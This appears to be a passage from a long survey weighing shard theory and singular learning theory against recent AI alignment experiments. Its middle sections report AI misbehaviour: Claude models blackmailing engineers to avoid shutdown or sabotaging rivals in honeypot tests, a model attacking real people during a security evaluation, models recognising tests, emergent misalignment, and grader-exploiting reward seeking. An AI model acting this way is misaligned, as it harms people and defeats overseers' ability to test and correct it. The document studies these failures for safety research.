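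*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a common explanation of emergent misalignment, which is that unrequested insecure code is more typical of a malicious or sarcastic character than of a competent assistant, so training on it moves the assistant towards that kind of character. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning on invalid solutions to maths problems, which are not dangerous in themselves, also makes a model more inclined to evil.

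Experiments that measure and change models' internal activity support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data involves the same small set of directions in this activity, and that these directions exist before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after fine-tuning, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. Fine-tuning had strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to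 being an assistant. Turning single features up or down could make an aligned model misbehave in up to 62% of answers, or return a misaligned one almost to normal.

*Persona-Model Collapse* proposes that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If it does, some of the misbehaviour comes from a loss of ability rather than a new value.

Shard theory did not predict emergent misalignment. A shard is active in contexts like those that built it, so the expected result was a habit of writing bad code when someone asks for code. Two results do fit Turner and Pope's original idea that training strengthens the computations behind an action. One is the security-course control, since the same code can come from a malicious computation or a helpful one. The other is a finding by Vetter and colleagues that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent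 misalignment, while synthetic pairs of instructions and responses with the same content did. A model may change more when it learns to give bad answers as the assistant than when it learns to predict someone else's bad writing. But a shard theorist could not have predicted that the strengthened computation would be a whole character.

SLT is also consistent with the result. Being malicious everywhere and writing bad code only on request would fit the training data about equally well, so the posterior would favour whichever had the lower learning coefficient. The theory doesn't imply that being malicious everywhere has the lower one.

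### Misbehaviour that depends on context

Developers would rarely fine-tune a model on nothing but bad data, so Dubiński and colleagues mixed bad data with good. They found that the model often still misbehaved, but only under certain conditions. In one experiment they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, and zero when the user was on a road trip.

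They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked for the answers as Python strings, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. The newer GPT-4.1 reached 43.3% at the highest proportion of insecure code. But on some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate proportion and then fell, which neither theory explains.

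Further training did not reliably remove the misalignment. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat, models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. Data like the security-course control can also cause more misalignment than first appeared. GPT-4.1 trained on such a dataset showed significant misalignment when the test prompts, like the training data, mentioned an educational purpose.

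Shard theory nearly predicted the form of these results. Pope had forecast that what an AI system pursues would vary with context, and here the bad disposition appears in contexts like those that produced it. The disposition also survived later training, much as Brown and Young's maze agents still favored blue diamonds after training on red crosses. The fish experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because any learner that fitted those recipes would have to treat fish differently. Shard theory did not predict the surprising result, which is that a rule about recipes spread to advice about money.

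Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models learned "conditional personas". The rates of misaligned answers can't show whether these personas compete, as in shard theory, or the network classifies the situation and adopts just one.

SLT suggests why a little good data might be enough to make misbehaviour conditional. Suppose that 600 of 6,000 examples show a harmless assistant, and that a solution that is malicious everywhere has a loss one unit higher on each of them. This adds 600 to its free energy. Lowering the learning coefficient by one reduces the free energy by only log 6,000, or about 8.7, so this solution would need a coefficient about 69 lower to beat one that is malicious only around code. But the loss gap is invented, and briefly fine-tuning a trained model is far from the conditions that the formula assumes.

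Another result shows a gap in shard theory, which has no measure of how similar two contexts are. In inoculation prompting, developers add a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, for example by saying that cheating is allowed on a coding task. This prevented misalignment on standard tests, but prompts that resembled the statement in form then triggered misalignment, even when they had the opposite meaning.

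### Documents about well-behaved AI

Models may acquire dispositions from pretraining text as well as from reinforcement. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns how an AI behaves from text about AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the text about AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on a version with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

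The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose between. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but the researchers wrote none for the other 1,503.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
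| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. All four models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference comparisons. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the model trained on ordinary text.

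These scenarios measure which of two actions the model picks for an AI assistant, which may differ from what it does in a long task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this with the same collection of documents, using three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, one on the same number about badly behaved AI, and one on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems, with no safety training.

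On scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. The kind of document made little difference on most tests of conversation, though on one, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better. The three models did not differ significantly on average across tests in which they acted as agents. OpenAI suggests that about 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion, although they got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of base training.

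Turner coined the phrase "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the worry that training models on text about misaligned AI makes them misaligned. Pope had pointed out in 2023 that labelling pretraining text as good or bad could make a model's training more like a child's. So shard theorists anticipated this line of work, but shard theory did not clearly predict the result, because in its main account reward forms values and prediction supplies concepts. Here, training on prediction alone changed what the models chose. A shard theorist can count lowering the prediction loss as another kind of reinforcement, but this makes the theory harder to test because it covers more cases.

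SLT doesn't predict which documents would produce which choices. Watanabe's theorems also assume that all the data come from one fixed distribution, so they don't establish whether the effects of pretraining should survive later training on different data.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) test the effect of early training more cleanly. Between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed, so the fine-tuning data alone did not determine the values. This supports the claim LawrenceC identified in shard theory, that values depend on the path of training. It is also an example of the underspecification that SLT researchers worry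 about, though SLT would not have predicted which values would result.

### Teaching actions and teaching reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied unethical behavior in Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. In fictional tests called honeypots, which offer a model an unethical way to achieve its goal, older Claude models sometimes sabotaged a rival's research or blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

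The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they instead trained it on responses generated to discuss ethics and values more often, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant acted much the same way in both datasets, so the added explanation seems to have caused the larger drop.

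They then tried conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. A dataset of 3 million tokens worked as well on the tests as about 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. This result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. They also found that documents about the constitution, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, could lower the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and that gains from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

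Direct training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

Shard theory is consistent with the failure of direct training, because a disposition built in one kind of situation may be inactive in others. It also fits the finding that, in one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the story was named Claude. The success of the advice dataset is harder to explain, because its conversations looked very unlike the honeypots and shared mainly moral content with them. With inoculation prompts, by contrast, similar wording mattered even when the meaning was opposite. A shard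 theorist can explain either result by choosing, after seeing it, which kind of similarity matters.

The importance of reasons is also related to ErisApprentice's objection about top-down influences on human values. The human analogy is suggestive, although children don't learn why stealing is wrong from 3 million tokens of edited advice. SLT doesn't address the role of reasons, because its formulas don't distinguish explained actions from unexplained ones.

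These experiments don't show that alignment training now generalises well. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgement, not a measured rate. It is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which the effects of training on some datasets carried over to new situations and others didn't, and Lindsey made it seven months later, when Anthropic had newer models. OpenAI's negative result is further evidence that alignment training can generalise poorly. Developers can find training that generalises, but so far they do it by trial and error, without a theory that predicts which kinds will.

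### Susceptibilities in small models

SLT researchers have measured susceptibilities, which are closer to predictions about training data. A susceptibility estimates how a property of a network would change if one kind of data became slightly more common. Baker and colleagues defined susceptibilities for the components of small language models in *Structural Inference* (2025).

Let φ be the property of interest, such as the loss on one set of examples, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over the posterior. Mix a small proportion h of new data into the training distribution. If ΔL(w) is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old, the total loss changes by hΔL(w), and the posterior weight of each parameter setting w is multiplied by exp(−nβhΔL(w)). Settings that do well on the new data gain weight. If those settings also tend to have a low φ, the average of φ falls. The susceptibility is the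 rate of this change divided by nβ,

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of changing the data without retraining. They sample weights around the trained network with SGLD, as they do for the local learning coefficient, and see which losses vary together.

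For the component measure Baker and colleagues used, the susceptibility is a kind of rate of change of the learning coefficient. It is more informative than the coefficient alone, because a litter-seeker and a red-seeker with the same coefficient would probably respond differently to more demonstrations with blue litter.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calculates a susceptibility for each token in its context and groups tokens that produce similar responses across the network. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, this produced 510 clusters, about half of which matched features from sparse autoencoders. The match is good evidence that the method detects real structure, because the two techniques work differently. But the clusters concern grammar, code and similar patterns in text. None of this work identifies a value, and finding many values in a model that small would be surprising.

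### Choosing data to change a preference

If researchers know how a network responds to data, they can ask which change in the data would produce a response they want. George Wang and Murfet call this patterning and set it out in *Patterning* (2026). Stack the susceptibilities in a table χ, with one row for each property and one column for each training example. For a desired change dμ in the properties, the recommended weight of example j is

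ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)ⱼ,

where α sets the strength of the change and χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which gives the smallest reweighting that should work.

Suppose the tidying robot has three demonstrations, one with blue litter and two with red, whose susceptibilities for its loss in a blue-litter room are −2, 1 and 1. To lower that loss by one unit, the pseudo-inverse gives changes of 0.33, −0.17 and −0.17. As a check, −2 × 0.33 − 0.17 − 0.17 is about −1. With α and β both equal to 1, the blue demonstration gets a weight of 1.33 and each red one gets 0.83.

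The first demonstrations of patterning used small transformers and synthetic tasks. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied it to a reward model with nine billion parameters. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores as the reward to train an assistant. Many reward models favour long or heavily formatted answers, because people often preferred the longer answer in the training data.

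To measure this bias, Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a better answer with a worse one in different styles. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is the better one in the easy pairs and the worse one in the hard pairs. They estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the losses on the easy and hard pairs, looked for new weights for the training pairs that would raise the easy loss and lower the hard loss, and retrained the reward model.

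| Accuracy | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Pairs with matching styles | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard pairs | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RewardBench 2, another benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gain on hard pairs is large, and reweighting by length did far worse. The weights also worked, without being recalculated, on models from the same family with two billion and 27 billion parameters. But accuracy on hard pairs rose from 29.9% to 65.9% for everyday chat and barely changed for code. The researchers also chose the target and the strength α by trying several, and they used RM-Bench both to design the change and to judge it. For about 5% of the pairs the recommended weight was negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The theory was therefore useful for deciding how to change the data, but it did not accurately predict how much the behaviour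 would change.

Weakening the preference for length also had a serious side effect. On requests that a model should answer, accuracy on easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, because a full answer is usually longer than a refusal and so refusals now looked better. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation. They could trace it because patterning attaches a weight to every pair, which is an advantage over trying datasets blindly.

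A reward model's preference for long answers is much closer to values than grammar is. Pope thinks ranking options is one way values show up, and a reward model only ranks options. But this preference is a matter of style, and a reward model does not pursue anything. Wang and colleagues present style bias as a test case, arguing that developers who can't control something so simple have little hope of controlling what matters more. To use the method on honesty, researchers would need examples on which an honest and a dishonest model had different losses, and SLT does not supply them.

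The experiment also supports some parts of SLT more than others. The formula for χ comes from a general result about how averages respond to small changes, which holds for regular models too. SLT adds some justification for estimating χ in singular models. A successful reweighting is therefore good evidence for the measurements, but weaker evidence for Watanabe's account of which solutions a posterior gives more weight.

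### When a model suspects a test

Most evidence about values in language models comes from behavioural tests, which become less informative when a model can recognise them. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests but had also become much better at realising when it was being tested, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

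A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model with good values always passes a test. A model with bad values passes whenever it suspects a test, which happens with probability t, and otherwise misbehaves with probability r. Its chance of passing is

P(pass | bad values) = t + (1 − t)(1 − r).

If r is 0.5 and the model never suspects anything, the chance of passing is 0.5. Each pass then doubles the odds that the values are good, and ten passes multiply them by about 1,000. If t is 0.96, the chance of passing is 0.98, and it takes about 340 passes to have the same effect. These figures assume that the tests are independent. If the model always recognises one kind of test, repeating that test adds no evidence.

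The real effect may be much smaller, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it is being tested, or may behave the same way regardless. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

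A model's bad behaviour can be informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that, in later simulations, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

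Measurements on the weights avoid part of the problem, because a model can't detect SGLD sampling and change its behavior in response. But the loss still comes from running the network on particular text. If all of that text looks like a test, the measurement shows only how the network handles tests. Weights that matter only when the input suggests nobody is watching would not affect the loss, just as the tidying robot's response to blue litter has no effect in a room where everything is red.

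Researchers therefore need realistic data whichever method they use. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model writes the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, which makes it less likely to detect that it is being tested. Researchers could also use these conversations to measure susceptibilities. If a component responded very differently to realistic conversations than to obvious tests on the same subject, researchers would know where to look for a difference in behaviour. They would still have to find out whether the component was involved in the model's values or only detected the style of a test.

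## From toy networks and theorems to frontier models

Researchers can train a maze agent from scratch, vary its training history and see what it pursues. The models they worry about are tens or hundreds of thousands of times larger, and developers train them quite differently. Any conclusion drawn from mazes or theorems about such models depends on which features of the small case also hold in the large one.

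### The systems compared

| System | Parameters | Training | Is its goal known? | Can researchers check every situation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agents | 3.5 to 4.8 million | One or two stages of reinforcement, from random weights | The intended goal is known, and tests can narrow down the learned one | Every pair of objects, but not every maze |
| Pythia-14M | 14 million | Prediction of text only | No goal beyond prediction is known | No |
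| 6.9-billion-parameter models | 6.9 billion | Prediction of text, sometimes followed by fine-tuning on conversations and preferences | The intended conduct may be known, but the learned values are not | No |
| Frontier models | Usually undisclosed | Prediction of text, fine-tuning, and reinforcement from people, other models and automatic checks | Developers publish what they intend, but the learned values are uncertain | No |

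In *Embryology of AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Hoogland and Murfet, Hoogland describes the problem as understanding models with 100 billion or a trillion parameters. But size may matter less than the other columns. Pythia-14M is only four times as large as the cheese-seeking mouse network, yet nobody can say what it pursues, if anything.

Researchers can't test even the mouse in every possible maze. If the corridors of a 13 × 13 maze join a 7 × 7 grid of squares without loops, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible layouts. But researchers can sample from them, because they have the program that generates the mazes. If a mouse made no mistakes in 10,000 random mazes, they could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about three in 10,000 mazes from that program. Nobody has a program that generates the situations a frontier model will encounter next year, so a similar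 run of good behaviour in tests doesn't establish a similar limit on its failure rate.

### Differences that could break the inference

The mouse in the maze learned about cheese while learning to go to it, but a language model already has concepts and characters from pretraining when it receives its first reward. Maze experiments could not have revealed emergent misalignment, because a maze agent has no characters for training to bring out.

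Having concepts before reinforcement also changes which values are easy to learn. What Brown and Young's agents learned most easily probably depended on their architecture, whereas for a language model it would depend largely on what the model had already learned to represent in pretraining. Murfet recounts on The Cognitive Revolution that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, suggested that fine-tuning probably repurposes existing circuits. Murfet thinks Anthropic's comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning are consistent with this. If Olah is right, researchers who look for values in newly built circuits, like the ones in the juice story, may miss them.

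Frontier models also go through more stages of training, and the stages differ in kind. Brown and Young changed the goal object once and kept everything else the same. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put language models through repeated cycles of misaligned and aligned fine-tuning. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but both it and its reversal depended heavily on superficial features of the data. For example, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Earlier work had linked misalignment to sudden changes in the weights added by fine-tuning, but in this study those changes did not consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour. Rao and colleagues did not measure the local learning coefficient (LLC), but their result is a reason for caution about inferring a change of values from a sudden change inside the model.

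Chance plays a larger part outside the maze too. When the mouse steps into an open square, it always arrives. The results of a frontier model's actions depend on users, websites and other programs that may respond differently each time, so a good action can go unrewarded and a bad one can succeed by luck. Suppose one version of the tidying robot gets litter into the bin 90% of the time and another 89%, because litter sometimes slips from the gripper. After about 1,900 attempts by each, the typical sampling error would still be as large as the gap. Over fewer attempts, training could easily reinforce the worse version by luck. An account of value formation that works where actions have fixed results may miss these effects of chance.

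The largest difference may be that frontier models can reason about their own training, which the mouse cannot do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) measures how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what its grader rewards. It compares two large open models with versions that had gone through reward-hacking training, which teaches a model to exploit its grader. In a test that set the grader's preference against the user's, the effect of the belief rose after this training from 29 to 83 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from zero to seven for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

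This result bears on Turner's argument that reinforcement generally won't produce agents that seek reward. The training was designed to encourage cheating, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. But the unmodified gpt-oss-120b already adjusted its behaviour to the grader to some extent. The maze results don't count against this evidence, because an agent with no concept of a grader couldn't have adjusted to one, however it was trained.

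### Findings, mechanisms and methods

Some results from small networks may carry over to large systems, but a particular finding will do so only if the large system shares nearly all the conditions that produced it. For example, the preference for shape over colour that Brown and Young found did not hold in the yellow-line maze experiment, so there is no reason to expect it in a language model.

A mechanism can carry over when the details change, provided that the same cause operates in both systems. In Brown and Young's agents, an existing preference for red slowed the learning of a preference for diamonds, because an agent that already reached the goal had little left to learn. Something similar should happen when engineers fine-tune a language model on demonstrations. If p is the probability that the model already gives to the correct next token, and z is that token's score before the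 model converts scores into probabilities, then

∂ log p / ∂z = 1 − p.

The push towards the correct token is 0.5 when its probability p is 0.5, but only 0.05 when p is 0.95. If a model already answers honestly because it expects someone to check, demonstrations of honesty would therefore change it very little, and might leave it dishonest when it expects no check. This is a prediction from the maze mechanism, not a result, and it assumes that separate influences on the model roughly add up, as they did in Brown and Young's equation. If fine-tuning instead replaced one persona with another, the order and size of the effects could be quite different.

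Singular learning theory (SLT) has its own candidate mechanism, the tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. Elliott and colleagues derived from this tradeoff that agents trained by reinforcement should start with simple, high-regret policies and move to more complex, low-regret ones. They found what they call opposing staircases in a grid world, where regret dropped sharply at several points in training while the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of complexity, rose. The mechanism carries over to large models only if gradient descent on them resembles SLT's idealised Bayesian learner at realistic amounts of data, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* gives reasons to doubt that the theory applies in that setting.

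Methods of measurement have carried over furthest from toy networks to larger models. A method carries over if its assumptions hold in the new system and researchers can check its results there independently. Mini and colleagues steered the mouse by adding and subtracting patterns of internal activity, and researchers studying emergent misalignment did much the same with a language model. The method worked in both systems, but the cheese vector changed behaviour only when subtracted, while the directions in the language model changed it when either added or subtracted.

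Researchers have extended SLT's measurements to larger networks in the same way. The clusters of tokens that *Towards Spectroscopy* found in Pythia-14M remained coherent when the susceptibilities came from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a hundred times as many. This is good evidence that the clusters are not an accident of one small model. LLC estimates are harder to check at scale because, as Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows the true value for a large transformer.

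### Murfet and Greenblatt on what small tests support

*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024) explains the theory through a conversation between two characters. When one asks how useful the theory is in practice, the other gives three examples: the toy autoencoder whose weights form polygons, networks that learn modular addition, and the stages in a language model of three million parameters. In the modular addition example, networks that memorise have very different coefficients from networks that generalise, so a researcher could tell them apart without testing them on new inputs.

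In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that researchers could have answered all the relevant questions in these examples by direct experiment. For instance, they can test whether a small network generalises by giving it new sums. Greenblatt added that the examples weren't analogous to cases where direct experiment is impossible, where a theory would be most valuable. Greenblatt stressed low confidence and little familiarity with the theory, but couldn't think of an application that was both plausible and considerably useful.

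Murfet replied that the experiments were meant to test a fundamental theory and should be judged as such. Murfet argued that a fundamental theory that passes its tests supports far more conclusions than experiments without one, and called the number of conclusions that evidence supports its "inductive strength". Murfet complained that machine learning is full of one-off experiments with stories attached that lead nowhere. Murfet also said the theory addresses underspecification, which matters for alignment because models with equally high safety scores can still differ.

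Greenblatt accepted that the theory had made some correct and non-trivial predictions in the experiments, but said this did not show that it was useful. The correct predictions might also have another explanation. When an ability needs several components to work together, performance tends to rise along an S-shaped curve, so a network can appear to learn in stages whether or not SLT is right. Greenblatt also expected the behaviours that matter most to be spread over many parameters and to form through many small changes, which would make them hard to locate.

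In 2023, Murfet used the free energy formula to predict stages in which a network's loss would stay roughly constant while its complexity fell. Hoogland and colleagues then found one such stage in their small language model and two in the networks trained on regression. This prediction does not obviously follow from the S-shaped curves. But it is about complexity, and Greenblatt wanted to know what a model would do.

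Murfet's argument reaches a conclusion about a frontier model from two uncertain premises, that the theory is right about the systems it describes and that the frontier model is one of those systems. Suppose the first premise has a probability of 0.9 and the second, given the first, has a probability of 0.3. The conclusion then has a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. If further toy experiments raised the first probability to 0.99, this lower bound would rise only to about 0.30. These numbers are invented, but they show why another success in a small network may do little to persuade a sceptic. Evidence that large models meet the theory's conditions would be more persuasive.

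Murfet asked whether Greenblatt would be less sceptical if SLT had non-trivial implications for how instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback affect models, and experiments confirmed them. Greenblatt agreed that interesting predictions in some case would change his view a lot, as would a notable improvement in predicting how models behave, even if only in some cases. Murfet granted that the practical benefits had not yet appeared.

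### Whether later work meets Greenblatt's condition

Wang and colleagues came closest to what Greenblatt asked for when they used reweighting to reduce style bias in a reward model, since reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also tried a more detailed target that treated chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question separately. The closest published alternative is SteerRM, which uses features from sparse autoencoders and needs no retraining.

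| Change in accuracy on RM-Bench, in percentage points | Easy pairs | Matching styles | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with three targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Reweighting with fifteen targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
| SteerRM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |

The second and third rows are almost identical. SteerRM's best reported gain on hard pairs, 13.2 points, is also close to the best gain from reweighting. The comparison is loose because the two methods were applied to different reward models. Still, a method not based on SLT did about as well, so the result doesn't show that the theory notably improves on the alternatives. The new weights did partly transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family, which suggests they captured something about the data.

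Another candidate is predicting what happens when researchers retrain a model on modified data. In the 2025 talk on AI safety, Hoogland reported that the team had reached what it believed was state-of-the-art performance on this task. The team's tool is the Bayesian influence function, a susceptibility that measures how a model responds when one training example is given more weight. The classical influence function requires inverting a table of the loss's curvatures, which is impossible if some direction has no curvature, as is common in singular models. Practitioners usually avoid this problem by adding a small number to every curvature. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inversion with a covariance over nearby weights, and shows that the leading term of the result is the classical function with the same adjustment.

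This comes close to Greenblatt's second condition, since predicting the effects of retraining means predicting behaviour. SLT also made a specific contribution by explaining why the classical version breaks down. But predicting the loss on individual examples is still some way from predicting whether a model will deceive its users. Researchers can also often retrain a model directly, so the method would be most useful for frontier models, where retraining to test each change in the data would be far too expensive.

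Independent evidence is more mixed. Ji and colleagues tested how much the LLC estimate adds to simpler measures in Pythia-1B. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the model's predictions, almost all of the estimate came from ordinary curvature, and the next correction was typically about 0.03% of the total at one representative setting. They also turned each component's output slightly up or down and measured how much the predictions changed. During training, changes in this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of removing the component. Once they accounted for this measure, the total curvature around a component had almost no remaining relationship with its importance.

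That supports Greenblatt's suspicion that direct experiments can often do the same job. It doesn't refute SLT, since the theory does not imply that complexity must measure a component's importance. Ji and colleagues also studied only one model and one main task.

An incident in Claude 4's training illustrates the same point. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Anthropic mistakenly left out a safety dataset, and the model learned to follow harmful instructions from developers that it should have refused. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, hopes SLT's tools could one day catch such mistakes during training. That would save time, but Anthropic found this one by testing the model's behaviour, and fixed it.

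Work since 2024 therefore only partly meets Greenblatt's condition. It includes some interesting predictions about the effects of data, including one in a model used for alignment training. It has not yet shown a clear advantage in predicting what a model will pursue, and it has not dealt with a case where direct tests fail. Hoogland described such a case in AXRP's *38.2* (2024), hoping that the theory would someday help detect a model planning a treacherous turn, in which the model behaves well until it can safely stop.

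Researchers could simulate that case with two teams. The first would train several models that all pass the same tests, and give some of them a hidden goal that appears only in rare circumstances. The second would receive the weights and training data, but would not be told the circumstances, and would have to predict which models would misbehave and when. If SLT's measurements helped the second team more than the best alternatives did, that would be strong evidence that they are useful. The teams could start with maze agents, which take little compute to train, and then move to language models.

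### Analogy and experiment in both programmes

SLT researchers use analogies to argue that their theory will matter, much as shard theorists use the human case. Hoogland's main example is the steam engine. In 1817 a boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich killed ten people, and Parliament set up a committee on steam engine safety, which recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. A scientific theory of heat came decades later. Hoogland compares safety valves to the guardrails on today's models and pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and argues that AI now needs its equivalent of thermodynamics.

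The history could also support Greenblatt. The committee recommended sensible precautions without a theory, by learning from failures and testing boilers directly. The analogy doesn't show whether the same approach will work for AI. A boiler doesn't behave differently because it recognises a pressure test, and people can investigate an explosion and build a safer engine. If the first serious failure of an AI system were too large to recover from, learning from failures would not be enough.

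A second analogy is with embryology. Hoogland shows a map of a zebrafish embryo in which cells repeatedly split into more specialised types. He suggests that there are far fewer transitions than final types, so studying the transitions could make a network much easier to understand. How much easier depends on whether the network is more like a single cell or the whole embryo. If every split is two-way, a cell that ends up as one of 1,024 types has gone through only ten splits, but the whole embryo contains 1,023 splits, almost as many as there are types. A network in which many components specialise separately may be more like the whole embryo.

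The analogy also gets weaker as networks grow. Murfet says that clear transitions appear in small systems, but nobody expects to see hundreds of distinct steps in a large model's loss curve. If 1,000 abilities each contributed a thousandth of the total improvement at a different time, the curve would look smooth. Researchers would need to measure particular components or kinds of data to find the separate steps. Philosophers' standards for analogies require the network to share the feature that made the embryo informative, and it is still uncertain whether large models do.

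Some of singular learning theory's comparisons with physics are much closer than others. The posterior and the free energy have the same mathematical form as quantities in statistical physics, so results from one field can be proved in the other. The hope of designing a model's values as materials scientists design a substance's properties rests on a looser comparison, since it assumes that engineers could specify and measure values as well as they can conductivity.

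Shard theorists use derivations and experiments as well as analogy. Turner's argument about reward starts from the formula for policy gradients, and the best evidence for separate influences on the mouse came from editing its network. Pope told Filan that deep learning is probably very difficult to reason about by analogy, and compared it to quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in everyday experience. Pope put human learning in the same category as deep learning, so his view is compatible with using people as evidence about networks, but it counts against trusting a resemblance without knowing how both systems learn.

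Some researchers want to combine human analogy with mathematical derivation. In *My hopes for alignment*, Garrett Baker, who later worked on susceptibilities, describes brains and AI systems as learning machines that both use a mixture of reinforcement and supervised learning. He hopes that a more developed version of singular learning theory could relate the goals that different learning processes produce and prove a limit on how much those goals can differ. If one of the learners were a human brain, such a theorem would guarantee some degree of alignment. In *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, a dialogue about this plan, the interviewer, kave, admits not understanding why people find phase transitions exciting.

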